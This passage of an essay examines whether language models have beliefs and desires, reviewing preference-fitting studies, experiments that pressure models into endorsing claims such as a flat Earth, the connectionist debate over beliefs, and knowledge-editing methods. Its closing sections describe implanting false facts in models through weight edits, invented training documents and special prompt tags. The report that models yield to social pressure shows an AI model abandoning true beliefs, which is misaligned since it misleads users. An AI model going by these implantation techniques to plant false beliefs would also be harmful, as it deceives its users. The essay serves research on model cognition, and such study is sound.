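One hidden number per case might still be too few, because a model's decisions could depend both on how likely it takes the disease to be and on how cautious it is about that sort of patient. Smolin and Wilder therefore added a second hidden number for each case, and separately tested more flexible links between the hidden number and the model's answers. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions, even for the weak models, so those models' erratic answers look more like noise than the effect of a second consistent attitude.

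For the best models, the single numerical report was over 90 per cent as predictive as a *z* inferred from all the answers. Asking such a model for a probability is therefore a good way to measure what guides its decisions, at least on questions like these.

### How much of this is about desire?

Twelve of the 16 prompts state a cut-off, a payoff or a cost, and the three likelihood prompts involve no stakes. The study therefore measures the model's beliefs while largely specifying its desires. A different credence can always be offset by different utilities, and the study avoids this problem by including in the instructions what the utilities should be.

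Testing a model with instructed cut-offs only works if the model adopts them. Smolin and Wilder checked this by comparing the point at which a model switched from no to yes with the cut-off in its instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they show, came closest to the instructed cut-offs. The weaker models often had different cut-offs for equivalent problems, and tended to require a higher probability when the decision was framed as a bet. Requiring a higher probability for bets could be risk aversion, so it doesn't prove that the models' beliefs are incoherent.

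A model can follow an instruction about costs without caring about them. All the prompts asked for reasoning before the answer, so a model could do very well on this test by writing down a probability and then applying the rule it had just read. Behaving this way may be enough for belief according to interpretationism, the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that best make rational sense of its behaviour. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

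Researchers can also measure desire by leaving the payoffs unstated and inferring them from the model's choices. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient was ill and, separately, for a decision to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. Leaving deferral aside, if a false alarm does harm *c*₁ and a missed illness does harm *c*₂, diagnosing is best when the probability of illness is above *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). A model that starts to diagnose when it reports a probability of 0.2 is acting as if a missed illness were four times as bad as a false alarm. This inference assumes that the reported probability is the model's credence. If its credence were only 0.1 when it reported 0.2, the same choices would imply that it treated a missed illness as nine times as bad.

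Yamin and colleagues found that many models chose fairly consistently, though not perfectly. However, the models were poor at describing the costs that explained their choices and at adopting costs that a user specified. These models were older than GPT-5.6 Terra, which may explain why they followed instructions less well. Still, their reports of their aims were much less reliable than a strong model's reports of what is likely.

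### Fitting utilities to choices

The best-known attempt to measure language models' preferences is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which asks models to choose between outcomes presented as certain. The researchers drew up 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question in both orders and usually ten times, because the answers varied.

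They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. In their model, the utility of an outcome *x* fluctuates around an average *μ*(*x*) with variance *σ*²(*x*), and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

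If a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, its preferences form a cycle, which no fixed utilities can fit. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced them in under 1 per cent. Larger models also valued a gamble at closer to the average value of its prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. They concluded that value systems had emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

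Their most disturbing result was that GPT-4o's preferences implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculated this exchange rate by fitting the utility of saving *N* people from each country with the formula *a* ln *N* + *b*.

A model that hardly responds to the number of lives can have an extreme exchange rate even if it only slightly favours one country. If *a* is the same for two countries, the exchange rate is *e* raised to the power of the difference in *b* divided by *a*. A rate of ten to one therefore requires a difference of 2.3 if *a* is 1, but only 0.23 if *a* is 0.1.

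The question format also affects the results. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeats the comparison between countries on two rating scales. A four-point scale that forced the model to favour one side again produced a hierarchy of countries, but a scale with a neutral midpoint produced more uniform scores. Mazeika and colleagues had already noticed that when two outcomes were close, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", regardless of the order in which the outcomes appeared. They took this as an expression of indifference and averaged over the two orders. That is reasonable, but it means that some of the finer distinctions in a fitted ranking may come from forced choices where the model had no real preference.

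### How stable the preferences are

GPT-4o's utilities barely changed when Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, reworded them, relabelled the options or placed the questions in long software logs. Later studies with other questions have found more variation. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), small models endorsed an action in 24 per cent of cases when the proposal was that people should do it, and in as many as 100 per cent when the proposal was that they should not. Commercial models were mostly steadier but still shifted substantially. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compares how 30 models traded off the short and long term in eight scenarios. Some models' preference for the long term changed by more than 20 percentage points between scenarios, while others' barely changed.

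*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) is more favourable to the utility approach. When a model must answer with a single token, the scores it computes for the possible answers have the same mathematical form as utilities in a standard economic model of choice. The choices derived from these scores were highly transitive. The researchers also trained a model to have a known level of risk aversion, and their method recovered that level from choices the model had not seen in training, so the method can find a utility function when a model has one. Its estimates of existing models' preferences varied almost fourfold between model families.

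A model may choose consistently because it repeats the same calculation, not because it has a stable desire. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) points out that many questions about risk have a single answer that a model can calculate by multiplying probabilities by payoffs. Models were closer to risk-neutral when they could reason before answering or see the options together, both of which make the calculation easier.

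A model can rank options consistently without desiring the ones it ranks highest. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute asked models to rank possible recipients of donations by preference and, as a control, alphabetically. The alphabetical rankings were almost perfect, but they are not evidence that the models prefer names early in the alphabet. To show that a ranking expresses a desire, we need evidence that it affects what the model does when it isn't asked to rank anything.

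### Do models act on what they say they prefer?

Slama and colleagues looked for such evidence in five leading models. They first established each model's order of preference among 72 entities, then asked it to advise a user who wanted to donate. The advice closely followed the preferences, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. The models also refused to give advice more often about entities they had ranked lower. But asking a model which entity a user should donate to is much like asking which one it prefers.

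Performance on an unrelated task is a better test. Slama and colleagues gave the models reading-comprehension questions and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the entity, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no relationship between preference and accuracy. On longer agentic tasks, preference made no detectable difference.

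Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a more tightly controlled experiment on seven models, though not the leading ones. They fitted utilities as Mazeika and colleagues had, and these predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. They told the model that the task was a competition and that, if its entry won, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome, such as saving a number of people or animals. Each model did each task once for an outcome it ranked high and once for one it ranked low. Three other models, which were not told about the outcomes, judged which piece was better.

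The piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. A bigger gap in utility did not raise this rate, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. Pieces written with an added instruction to try hard won 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models had not already been doing their best. Calling the model "world-class" rather than "skilled" also improved its work.

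Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences are not desires that motivate the models. Their result is strong evidence against the idea that a fitted utility function is a general-purpose goal. It is weaker evidence that the models have no desires about the outcomes, because a model that thought the sponsor was made up would have no reason to write a better essay, whatever it wanted. A commenter on *do llms have desires*, a forum post about the experiment, remarked that it is hard to make lives depend on an essay while keeping the task realistic. The models did write worse when the prize went to a harmful cause than when there was no sponsor, and those entries won only 40.5 per cent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that training had probably taught the models to reject, so this may be a trained aversion to a topic or something more like not wanting the cause to succeed.

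Models also show different preferences in questionnaires than in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave considerable weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when researchers asked them directly, but less when they were playing strategically. People can also be more generous in surveys than in practice, but we have many other reasons to think that a person wants something, while a questionnaire may be most of the evidence that a language model does.

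### Beliefs under pressure

A belief should also survive some argument. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for beliefs so central that a model would keep them even when it couldn't answer an argument against them. A person, for example, wouldn't stop believing that the Earth is round just because she lost a debate, since many of her other beliefs depend on it.

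The researchers chose five propositions: that the Earth is not flat, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that 2 + 2 = 4, and that the capital of Spain is Madrid, not Barcelona. In each conversation, they first presented the model with a false claim that contradicted one of these propositions. After the model rejected it, they applied pressure without offering any evidence about the claim. They told the model that it was only repeating its training data, appealed to friendship and trust, used its earlier concessions against it, and criticised the way it was arguing. They counted the model as giving in if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement.

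All eight models from October 2025 gave in, typically within three to eight turns. Eight successors, tested in February 2026, were often harder to persuade, and some rejected appeals to friendship that had worked on the earlier models. But Sokol and colleagues still found a way to make each of them give in. A typical model conceded that its confidence only reflected its training data, then that it had no independent way to check its reasoning, and finally that it couldn't rule out the false claim.

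These results show that the models' commitment to the five propositions can fail, but not how easily. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times, counted a single failure as enough, and didn't test people in the same conversations. Suspending judgement about arithmetic after a long argument about scepticism is also much less surprising than asserting that 2 + 2 = 5. Philosophy students sometimes suspend judgement in this way and still use arithmetic in everyday life.

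It is also unclear whether a model that gives in has changed its mind or is only pretending to agree. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, it described horizons as boundaries and the sun as a lamp crossing the ceiling of a vast room. Someone who had adopted the belief and was working out its consequences might say this, but a novelist could write the same. Sokol and colleagues excluded explicitly hypothetical answers, but acknowledge that they couldn't detect pretence the model didn't announce. Asking the model to plan a long-haul flight later in the same conversation might help distinguish the two, since a pretence is less likely than a belief to affect an unrelated task.

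### Whose beliefs and desires?

A model that has agreed in one conversation that the Earth is flat will reject the claim again in a new conversation. Its weights have not changed. So if anything came to believe that the Earth is flat, it might have been the weights together with the text of the first conversation, or the character the model was playing in it, but not the trained model itself.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's belief depends on the conversation. They asked a model to reason about a case, such as whether a player was a werewolf, without asking for a probability. Because a model chooses its words partly at random, they could collect five different passages of reasoning about the same case. They then continued from each passage five times, each time asking for a probability. If the belief depended on the conversation, and not only on the trained model, answers that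 followed the same passage should resemble one another more than answers that followed different passages.

They did this for 30 cases in each domain with two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. Which passage the model had written accounted for about half of the variation in its answers to a given case. In a further experiment, they put all 16 prompts to the model after each passage and inferred *z* from some of the answers. This *z* generally predicted the other answers best when they followed the same passage, but it usually also helped predict answers that followed a different one. So conversations with the same model start from much the same beliefs and then diverge as the model reasons.

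The character's influence is clearest for desires. Mazeika and colleagues also told a model that it was a particular politician and fitted utilities to its answers. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those of Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. The same weights can therefore produce several coherent but very different utility functions. The helpful assistant that most users talk to is also a character, which the model is trained to play by default, so the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues found in ordinary use may belong to that character.

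In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the characters a model plays have anything in common. They let a model choose which of two tasks to do, first as the default assistant and then in other roles, including an evil one. The evil character's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.15). Yet when the researchers trained a formula to predict the assistant's preferences from the model's internal activations, its predictions also correlated modestly with the evil character's preferences (0.24). The characters seem to share some of the mechanisms for ranking options, though they rank them differently. The researchers found no clear sign of an underlying set of preferences that persisted through every role.

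Researchers could use Smolin and Wilder's method to ask the same question about belief. They would infer *z* from what a model says as the assistant, then use it to predict what the model says in another role. If the predictions were good, there would be little reason to attribute separate beliefs to the character. Bad predictions would be harder to interpret, because an actor's lines don't match the actor's own beliefs either.

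## Separate symbols, and the argument that networks without them have no beliefs

Behaviour doesn't always settle what a system believes, so researchers may also look for beliefs inside it. What they should look for depends on what a belief is. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave an unusually definite account, and beliefs and desires would be easy to find in any machine that fitted it. Neural networks don't seem to fit it, and in 1990 three philosophers argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, nobody has any beliefs.

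### Sentences in boxes

Fodor held that thinking consists of computations on sentences in an inner code, which he called the language of thought. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, gives the example of believing that Clinton is a Democrat. On Fodor's view, someone who believes this stands in a particular computational relation to an inner sentence with that meaning. Someone who wants Clinton to be a Democrat stands in a different relation to the same sentence.

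Philosophers often picture these relations as boxes. A sentence in the belief box can serve as a premise in reasoning, and perception can put it there or take it out. A sentence in the desire box starts a search for ways to make it true. The boxes need not be separate places, since a programmer could keep all the sentences together and mark each one with a B or a D, as long as the program processed the two groups in these different ways.

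Suppose the woman lying in bed has an inner sentence LOCKED(FRONT DOOR). If it is in her belief box, she stays in bed. If it is only in her desire box, and her belief box contains NOT LOCKED(FRONT DOOR), she gets up and turns the key. She then sees that the door is locked, so a copy of the sentence goes into her belief box and the search stops. The sentence gives her attitude its content and the box gives it its mode, so Searle's formula S(r) literally describes the machine's parts. Moving the sentence to another box changes only the mode, while replacing FRONT DOOR with FIRE EXIT changes only the content.

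Anyone who knew the code could list such a system's attitudes by reading the sentences in each box. They would still have to explain why the symbol LOCKED means locked, since the program processes it only as a pattern.

Even on this view, most beliefs don't have their own sentence. Nearly everyone believes that elephants are bigger than teaspoons, but few people have ever thought about it. Egan notes that no system could hold a separate sentence for everything a person believes, so Fodor's followers reserve sentences for the beliefs that take part in thinking and treat the rest as dispositions. She adds that they have not explained how a disposition comes to take part in thinking when the belief is needed.

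### What common sense seems to require

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) asked what everyday talk of beliefs requires, whether or not Fodor is right about inner sentences. They treated everyday, or "folk", psychology as a theory that uses beliefs and desires to explain behaviour, much as chemists once used phlogiston, a supposed substance, to explain burning. They argued that this theory is committed to propositional modularity, the claim that attitudes such as beliefs and desires are functionally discrete, semantically interpretable and causally active.

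Attitudes are semantically interpretable if each has a content, such as that the train will be late. Common-sense generalisations about people rely on these contents. For example, people who believe that snow in the mountains will delay the train, and then learn that there is snow in the mountains, usually come to believe that the train will be late.

Common sense also treats attitudes as functionally discrete. For example, we can say that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys were in the refrigerator. Ramsey and colleagues accept that Henry could not have had this belief without knowing about cars and refrigerators. Egan adds that he must also have forgotten whatever follows directly from it, such as that something of his was in the refrigerator. So common sense requires only enough independence for Henry to forget where his keys are without also forgetting that Paris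 is in France.

To show what they meant by causally active, Ramsey and colleagues described Alice, who has two reasons to go to her office. She wants to send some e-mail, which she can do from there, and she wants to talk to her research assistant, who she believes will be there. Either desire would be enough to make her go. Yet common sense allows that she went only because she wanted to talk to her assistant, and that the e-mail played no part this time. In the earlier examples, an observer didn't know which desires a person had. Here we know that Alice has both, and there still seems to be a further fact about which one made her go.

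Inspector Clouseau is in the same position with beliefs. The butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He might have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

In a semantic network, an older type of computer model of memory, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing the others, and can check whether the program used that node to answer a particular question.

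### Networks A and B

Ramsey and colleagues built a small neural network, Network A, that could do part of the same job without such nodes. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded each proposition as 16 binary digits, eight for the animal and eight for what it has. For example, "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. They trained the network on 16 propositions, ten true and six false, until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one.

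The network also generalised to propositions outside its training set, giving the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights. It also has five biases, which are fixed numbers that the hidden and output units add to their weighted sums. These 73 numbers contain everything the network learned. The codes for "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills" (11110000 00000011) both have a 1 in the first, second, fifteenth and sixteenth places. The 16 weights leading from those inputs therefore contribute to both answers, as do the four weights leading to the output unit and all five biases. Changing these numbers to remove the fact about dogs would risk changing the answer about fish.

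Ramsey and colleagues concluded that no part of Network A represents that dogs have fur. They argued that it therefore makes no sense to ask whether the network used this information when it answered a question about cats. But the question should make sense if the network has beliefs as common sense understands them.

They then trained Network B in the same way on the same 16 propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the extra proposition would be an extra node. The weights of Networks A and B differed in many places, and they could not single out any of the differences as the new fact. They could have trained any number of networks that stored "Dogs have fur", and these would have had nothing in common describable in terms of weights and units. In common-sense psychology, however, people who believe that dogs have fur are alike in a way that helps to explain what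 they do.

The differences between the weights of Networks A and B don't show that an extra fact has to be spread across the whole network, because training a network twice on the same facts, from different random starting weights, also usually produces weights that differ throughout. A better test would be to start from Network A and look for a change that adds "Fish have eggs" without disturbing the other 16 answers.

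### A conditional conclusion

Ramsey and colleagues claimed only that if the best account of human memory turns out to be a network of a certain kind, then beliefs do not exist. The network must store information in a widely distributed way, and its hidden units must not stand for anything recognisable. It must also be a rival to explanations in terms of symbols, because if it only describes how the brain carries out a symbolic process, the symbols are still there at a higher level.

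Because the claim is conditional, someone certain that people have beliefs can accept it and conclude that such networks are bad models of people. Ramsey and colleagues expected Fodor to do that. They gave a similar answer to critics who said that tiny networks could never grow to handle thousands of propositions, or learn a new fact without massive retraining. If these critics were right, the "if" part would be false, but the conditional would still hold.

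The objection that the network is a poor model of the system does not apply to a language model, because the network *is* the system. Language models have also resolved the worry about scale. Whether they meet the other conditions is still open, since a network may have recognisable representations that are hard to find, or may carry out something like a symbolic process.

The conclusion also depends on how different a network's states are from beliefs. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but Copernicus's theory still included them, whereas phlogiston turned out not to exist. Ramsey and colleagues thought that if nothing in the network resembled beliefs, then beliefs didn't exist either, though they admitted that this was a judgement call.

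The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, whose description of neural networks Ramsey and colleagues used, thought that neural networks stand to older models of the mind roughly as quantum mechanics stands to classical mechanics. They saw that this comparison would make it easier to hold that beliefs exist, because the objects of classical mechanics arguably still exist according to quantum mechanics. They thought a better comparison was with caloric, the fluid that physicists once identified with heat and later rejected.

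### Could the beliefs be there but hard to see?

Some critics replied that Network A might store its propositions separately in a way nobody has noticed. A word processor can scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, so that someone inspecting the memory would struggle to find it. Yet a programmer who understood the system could erase that sentence and leave the rest alone. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they couldn't rule out such storage in neural networks and that discovering it would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to their critics to find it.

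Other critics looked for beliefs in the hidden units' activations. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Each proposition produces its own pattern, so perhaps the pattern is the belief. Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last much longer than activations do. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but probably weren't thinking about it until now. But Network A has only one pattern of activation at a time. A language model has many more, but it doesn't keep all its stored facts active at once.

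The critics could then say that a lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce the right pattern. This is close to Chalmers's proposal that a network's dispositional attitudes would be in its weights. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that such dispositions last, but denied that they are separate causes. Clouseau's belief about the train can be active while his belief about the hotel is idle. But in Network A, the same weights produce every pattern, so they saw no way to say that one disposition was active and another was not.

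The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a way to say which of a person's beliefs caused an action. Stich reports the proposal and replies to it in *Do True Believers Exist?* Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. She would not have called if she had not believed that there had been a crash, but she would have called even if she had not believed that cats have fur. For Clark, this difference is why the belief about the crash caused the call and the belief about cats did not, whether or not the two beliefs have separate places in her brain.

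Stich replied with a case in which Clouseau relies on his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion, so Clark's test would wrongly imply that the train belief was not the cause. Any simple test of this form can fail when a second cause would have produced the same result. Stich's reply therefore shows that we need to know more about how a network reached its answer than what it would have answered without the belief. It doesn't show that the beliefs in a distributed network never act separately.

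In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel attacked the reasoning more directly. They took Ramsey and colleagues to assume that if the same units and connections encode several representations, all of them are causally active whenever one is, and they built a network as a counterexample. The two-unit network that tracked the door and the light, with values *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, shows how a counterexample is possible. If a third unit takes half the sum of those values, the result is *a*, the strength of the evidence about the door, whatever *b* is. Both units are active and carry information about the light, but only the information about the door affects the third unit.

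The objection that *a* and *b* are not truly distributed, because a simple sum separates them cleanly, makes "truly distributed" mean "impossible to separate". Under that definition, seeing that each unit takes part in many representations would not be enough to show that a network is distributed.

### Does common sense care how beliefs are stored?

Egan thought the argument failed even if no such separation was possible. She accepted that common sense treats beliefs as inner causes that we can gain and lose more or less separately, but denied that those causes must also appear as separate parts in a lower-level scientific description of the system.

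Her example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists treat it as a distinct thing with a distinct effect. A biochemist who looks at the complicated structure that makes up the gene may find nothing special about it, and the gene may not appear in the laws of biochemistry. We still accept that the gene has effects. Similarly, a belief could be a real cause even if the corresponding collection of weights looked arbitrary to someone studying the network.

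Egan also argued that ordinary people have no views on how beliefs are stored. Children can attribute beliefs and desires by six or seven, and no evidence suggests that they have a theory about the parts of the mind. Her position, which she called minimalism, still rules out beliefs in some systems that behave like people. If Martian scientists controlled a robot's movements and speech remotely, it might behave exactly like a person, but its behaviour would not come from beliefs and desires of its own.

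In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan put a similar point as a dilemma. If propositional modularity requires only that something in the system produce beliefs that act separately, almost any design could satisfy it. If it requires the system itself to have separate parts for separate beliefs, it goes beyond what common sense claims.

Minimalism is convincing about storage, but Alice's case still needs explaining. If she went to the office because of one desire and not the other, then what happens in her when she acts on the first must differ in some way from what happens when she acts on the second, though the two desires need not be stored in different places. Experiments are needed to find out whether a neural network contains differences of this kind.

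Stich himself came to doubt the step from "common sense is wrong about beliefs" to "there are no beliefs". Whether it follows depends on what the word "belief" refers to. It might refer to whatever fits most of what we say about beliefs, or to whatever inner states we have been talking about all along, however wrong we were about them. Stich suspected that when a theory is badly mistaken, there is often no right answer about what its terms refer to.

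### Changing one fact in a language model

Researchers can now run the test that was missing from the work on Networks A and B, using models that have learned far more than 16 propositions. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to change single facts in an early language model. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) explains how they did it and what it might mean for the old debate.

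Meng and colleagues first looked for the activations that mattered most when the model completed a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They corrupted the activations until the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought it back. The artificial neurons in the middle layers were important. They proposed that these neurons work like a memory in which a pattern for the subject, the key, calls up a pattern for what the model has learned about it, the value. Their editing method, ROME, changes the weights so that the key for the Eiffel Tower calls up a value that leads to "Rome" instead of "Paris".

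A small example shows how this could work even though every weight serves many facts. Suppose a unit receives two numbers and outputs *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. The key for the Eiffel Tower is (0.6, 0.8) and the key for the Brandenburg Gate is (0.8, −0.6). We want to raise the output for the Eiffel Tower by an amount *d*, so we add 0.6*d* to *w*₁ and 0.8*d* to *w*₂. The outputs then change as follows:

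Eiffel Tower: 0.6 × 0.6*d* + 0.8 × 0.8*d* = *d*

Brandenburg Gate: 0.8 × 0.6*d* − 0.6 × 0.8*d* = 0

Changing both weights changed only the Eiffel Tower's output, even though the outputs for both landmarks depend on both weights. So a proposition can change alone even when each weight helps to store many propositions, as Ramsey and colleagues emphasised. But sharing weights makes side effects likely. The output for a third landmark with the key (1, 0) would change by 0.6*d*, because its key overlaps with the Eiffel Tower's. ROME works with much longer keys and uses statistics about other keys to limit these side effects.

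The edits carried over to other wordings of the same fact and usually left unrelated facts unchanged. After one edit placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, the model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower.

Budding takes these results as preliminary evidence that language models have tacit knowledge, in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. Tacit knowledge in this sense requires more than behaviour that conforms to a rule, but the rule need not be written out inside the system. For example, one network might have memorised separate answers to "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to", while another answers both through a single inner mechanism. They behave alike, but only the second has tacit knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Davies called the requirement for a shared mechanism causal systematicity.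 An experimenter can test for it by changing the mechanism, which should change all the answers about the Eiffel Tower's location and no others.

Davies also required that all inputs about the same thing share an identical inner feature, and he thought distributed networks failed this requirement. Smolensky had pointed out that a network's pattern for coffee in a cup differs somewhat from its pattern for coffee in a jar. Budding replies that similar patterns are enough if they lead to the same processing, and that language models represent similar words with similar vectors.

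Her argument connects the debate about separate causes to an experiment, but it doesn't establish that models have beliefs. She sets aside whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in the ordinary sense. Speakers can follow a grammatical rule they couldn't state, but they use it only for speaking, whereas they can use a belief for almost anything. She also reports that Peter Hase and colleagues found that editing other layers works about as well as editing the ones where Meng and colleagues had located the fact. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the model stored the original fact.

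### What else changes

Researchers usually test an edit by checking whether the model gives the new answer to the original prompt and to paraphrases of it, and whether its unrelated answers stay the same. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists these three tests and cites a 2025 study in which edits that passed on the original prompt often did worse with natural questions, with free-form answers, or when researchers made a series of edits. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports a related problem with facts edited in from a longer text. Models recall these facts much better when the original text comes before the question, which suggests that the models have learned part of a text more than a separate fact.

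Some side effects of an edit are desirable. A person who learns that a footballer has changed clubs should also change her mind about which city he plays in, but not about his nationality. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) distinguishes desirable ripple effects from undesirable ones and describes a tension between them. Related facts should change together, but an edit can also corrupt facts that the model merely represents similarly. We ordinarily expect the changes that follow from a belief's content, so it is harder to make sense of a system that forgets where a footballer was born when it learns about his new club.

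Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, measured how far such damage spreads in four recent models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They built a graph of facts from Wikipedia, linking any two that shared a person, place or thing. They trained each model to replace a fact with a false one, such as that Lyon is the capital of France, and retested it on facts up to five links away that it had answered correctly before the training. The models answered wrongly in roughly 36 per cent of about 139,000 such tests.

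About 90 per cent of the tests involved names that were not very alike, so confusion between similar names wasn't the main cause of the damage. Facts whose answers appear in many other facts were the most vulnerable, and changing one of them generally did the most harm to other facts. We would expect roughly this pattern if many facts share the same weights. But Zhang and colleagues changed the models by further training, which is less targeted than ROME, and the damage was smaller when they also rehearsed a few popular facts during training. So the amount of interference depends partly on the method, not only on how models store facts.

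Even a targeted edit may not replace one fact with another. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, studied ROME and a related method, MEMIT, which can change many facts at once. In one of their examples, an edit changes the model's answer about what Marie Curie discovered from "radium" to "krypton". They looked for a small set of weights in the edited layer that they could set to zero to restore the original answer. One set worked for most edits, whatever the fact. In three models, it restored the model's preference for the original answer in 68 to 82 per cent of edits they had not used to find it.

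If the edit had erased the fact about radium, removing weights could hardly have brought it back so often. Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits suppress the old fact by adding a strong signal that later layers attend to too much. In one model, ROME raised the average probability of the answer from 0.045 for the original facts to 0.87 for the edited ones. This kind of suppression may explain why edits often fail to change related facts. It also makes it hard to say what the edited model believes, because the model no longer outputs "radium" but still has the information, which may affect answers that the edit doesn't reach. Since the same weights support edits about many different facts, removing them also differs from deleting one sentence from a belief box.

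### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

A model could repeat a new fact without believing it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how similarly a model treated implanted facts and facts it had learned in its original training. They asked whether the model used an implanted fact in other tasks, maintained it when challenged, and represented it internally the same way it represented true statements.

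Researchers compared three ways of implanting 24 false claims, mostly in the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3. They told the model the claim in a persuasive prompt, edited its weights with a successor to ROME, or trained it further on tens of thousands of invented documents written as if the claim were true. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see how far this claim affected the model's work on other tasks, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner.

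Direct editing did worst, often implanting one aspect of a claim without its consequences. Prompted models used the claims in many tasks but tended to give them up under pressure. Models trained on the invented documents used most claims widely and defended them. They usually kept to the claims even when the researchers told them that they had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, or when another model argued against the claims for four turns.

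Document training was less successful with claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the mistakes in a text that stated the law, it correctly said that the law was false. It is hard to say whether this model believed the law. When a person relies on an assumption in one setting and rejects it in another, we usually say that she was supposing it or that she was confused.

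The results of the internal tests were also mixed. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from activations, to distinguish true statements from false ones. It classified most of the implanted claims as true, including those from prompts, but prompted models abandoned their claims easily, so passing this test doesn't show that a model holds a belief firmly. In a smaller model, they then trained a stricter probe to pick out implanted falsehoods. It detected most of them, but not the most plausible claims from document training. The model may still have believed the claims that were detected, since the probe may have picked up some oddity of the invented documents.

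Training on invented documents can have side effects too. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, measured how well models distinguish real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or an invented river. Using documents to implant a single false fact made models worse at this. The training had changed more than the one belief, and the additional change did not follow from that belief's content.

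Sutradhar and Roger wanted to avoid retraining a model for every fact. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document placed after a special tag containing the relevant fact. They then put new facts in the tag. They counted an answer as showing belief if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the original model did this 9 per cent of the time. A model trained on 100 facts did so 65 per cent of the time, and a model trained on 10,000 facts 86 per cent.

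The tag is much like Fodor's belief box, because the model has learned to treat any sentence in it as true. A user can add or remove the sentence without changing any weights. When the researchers translated the model's intermediate activations into words, terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared far less often than in the original model given the same false facts.

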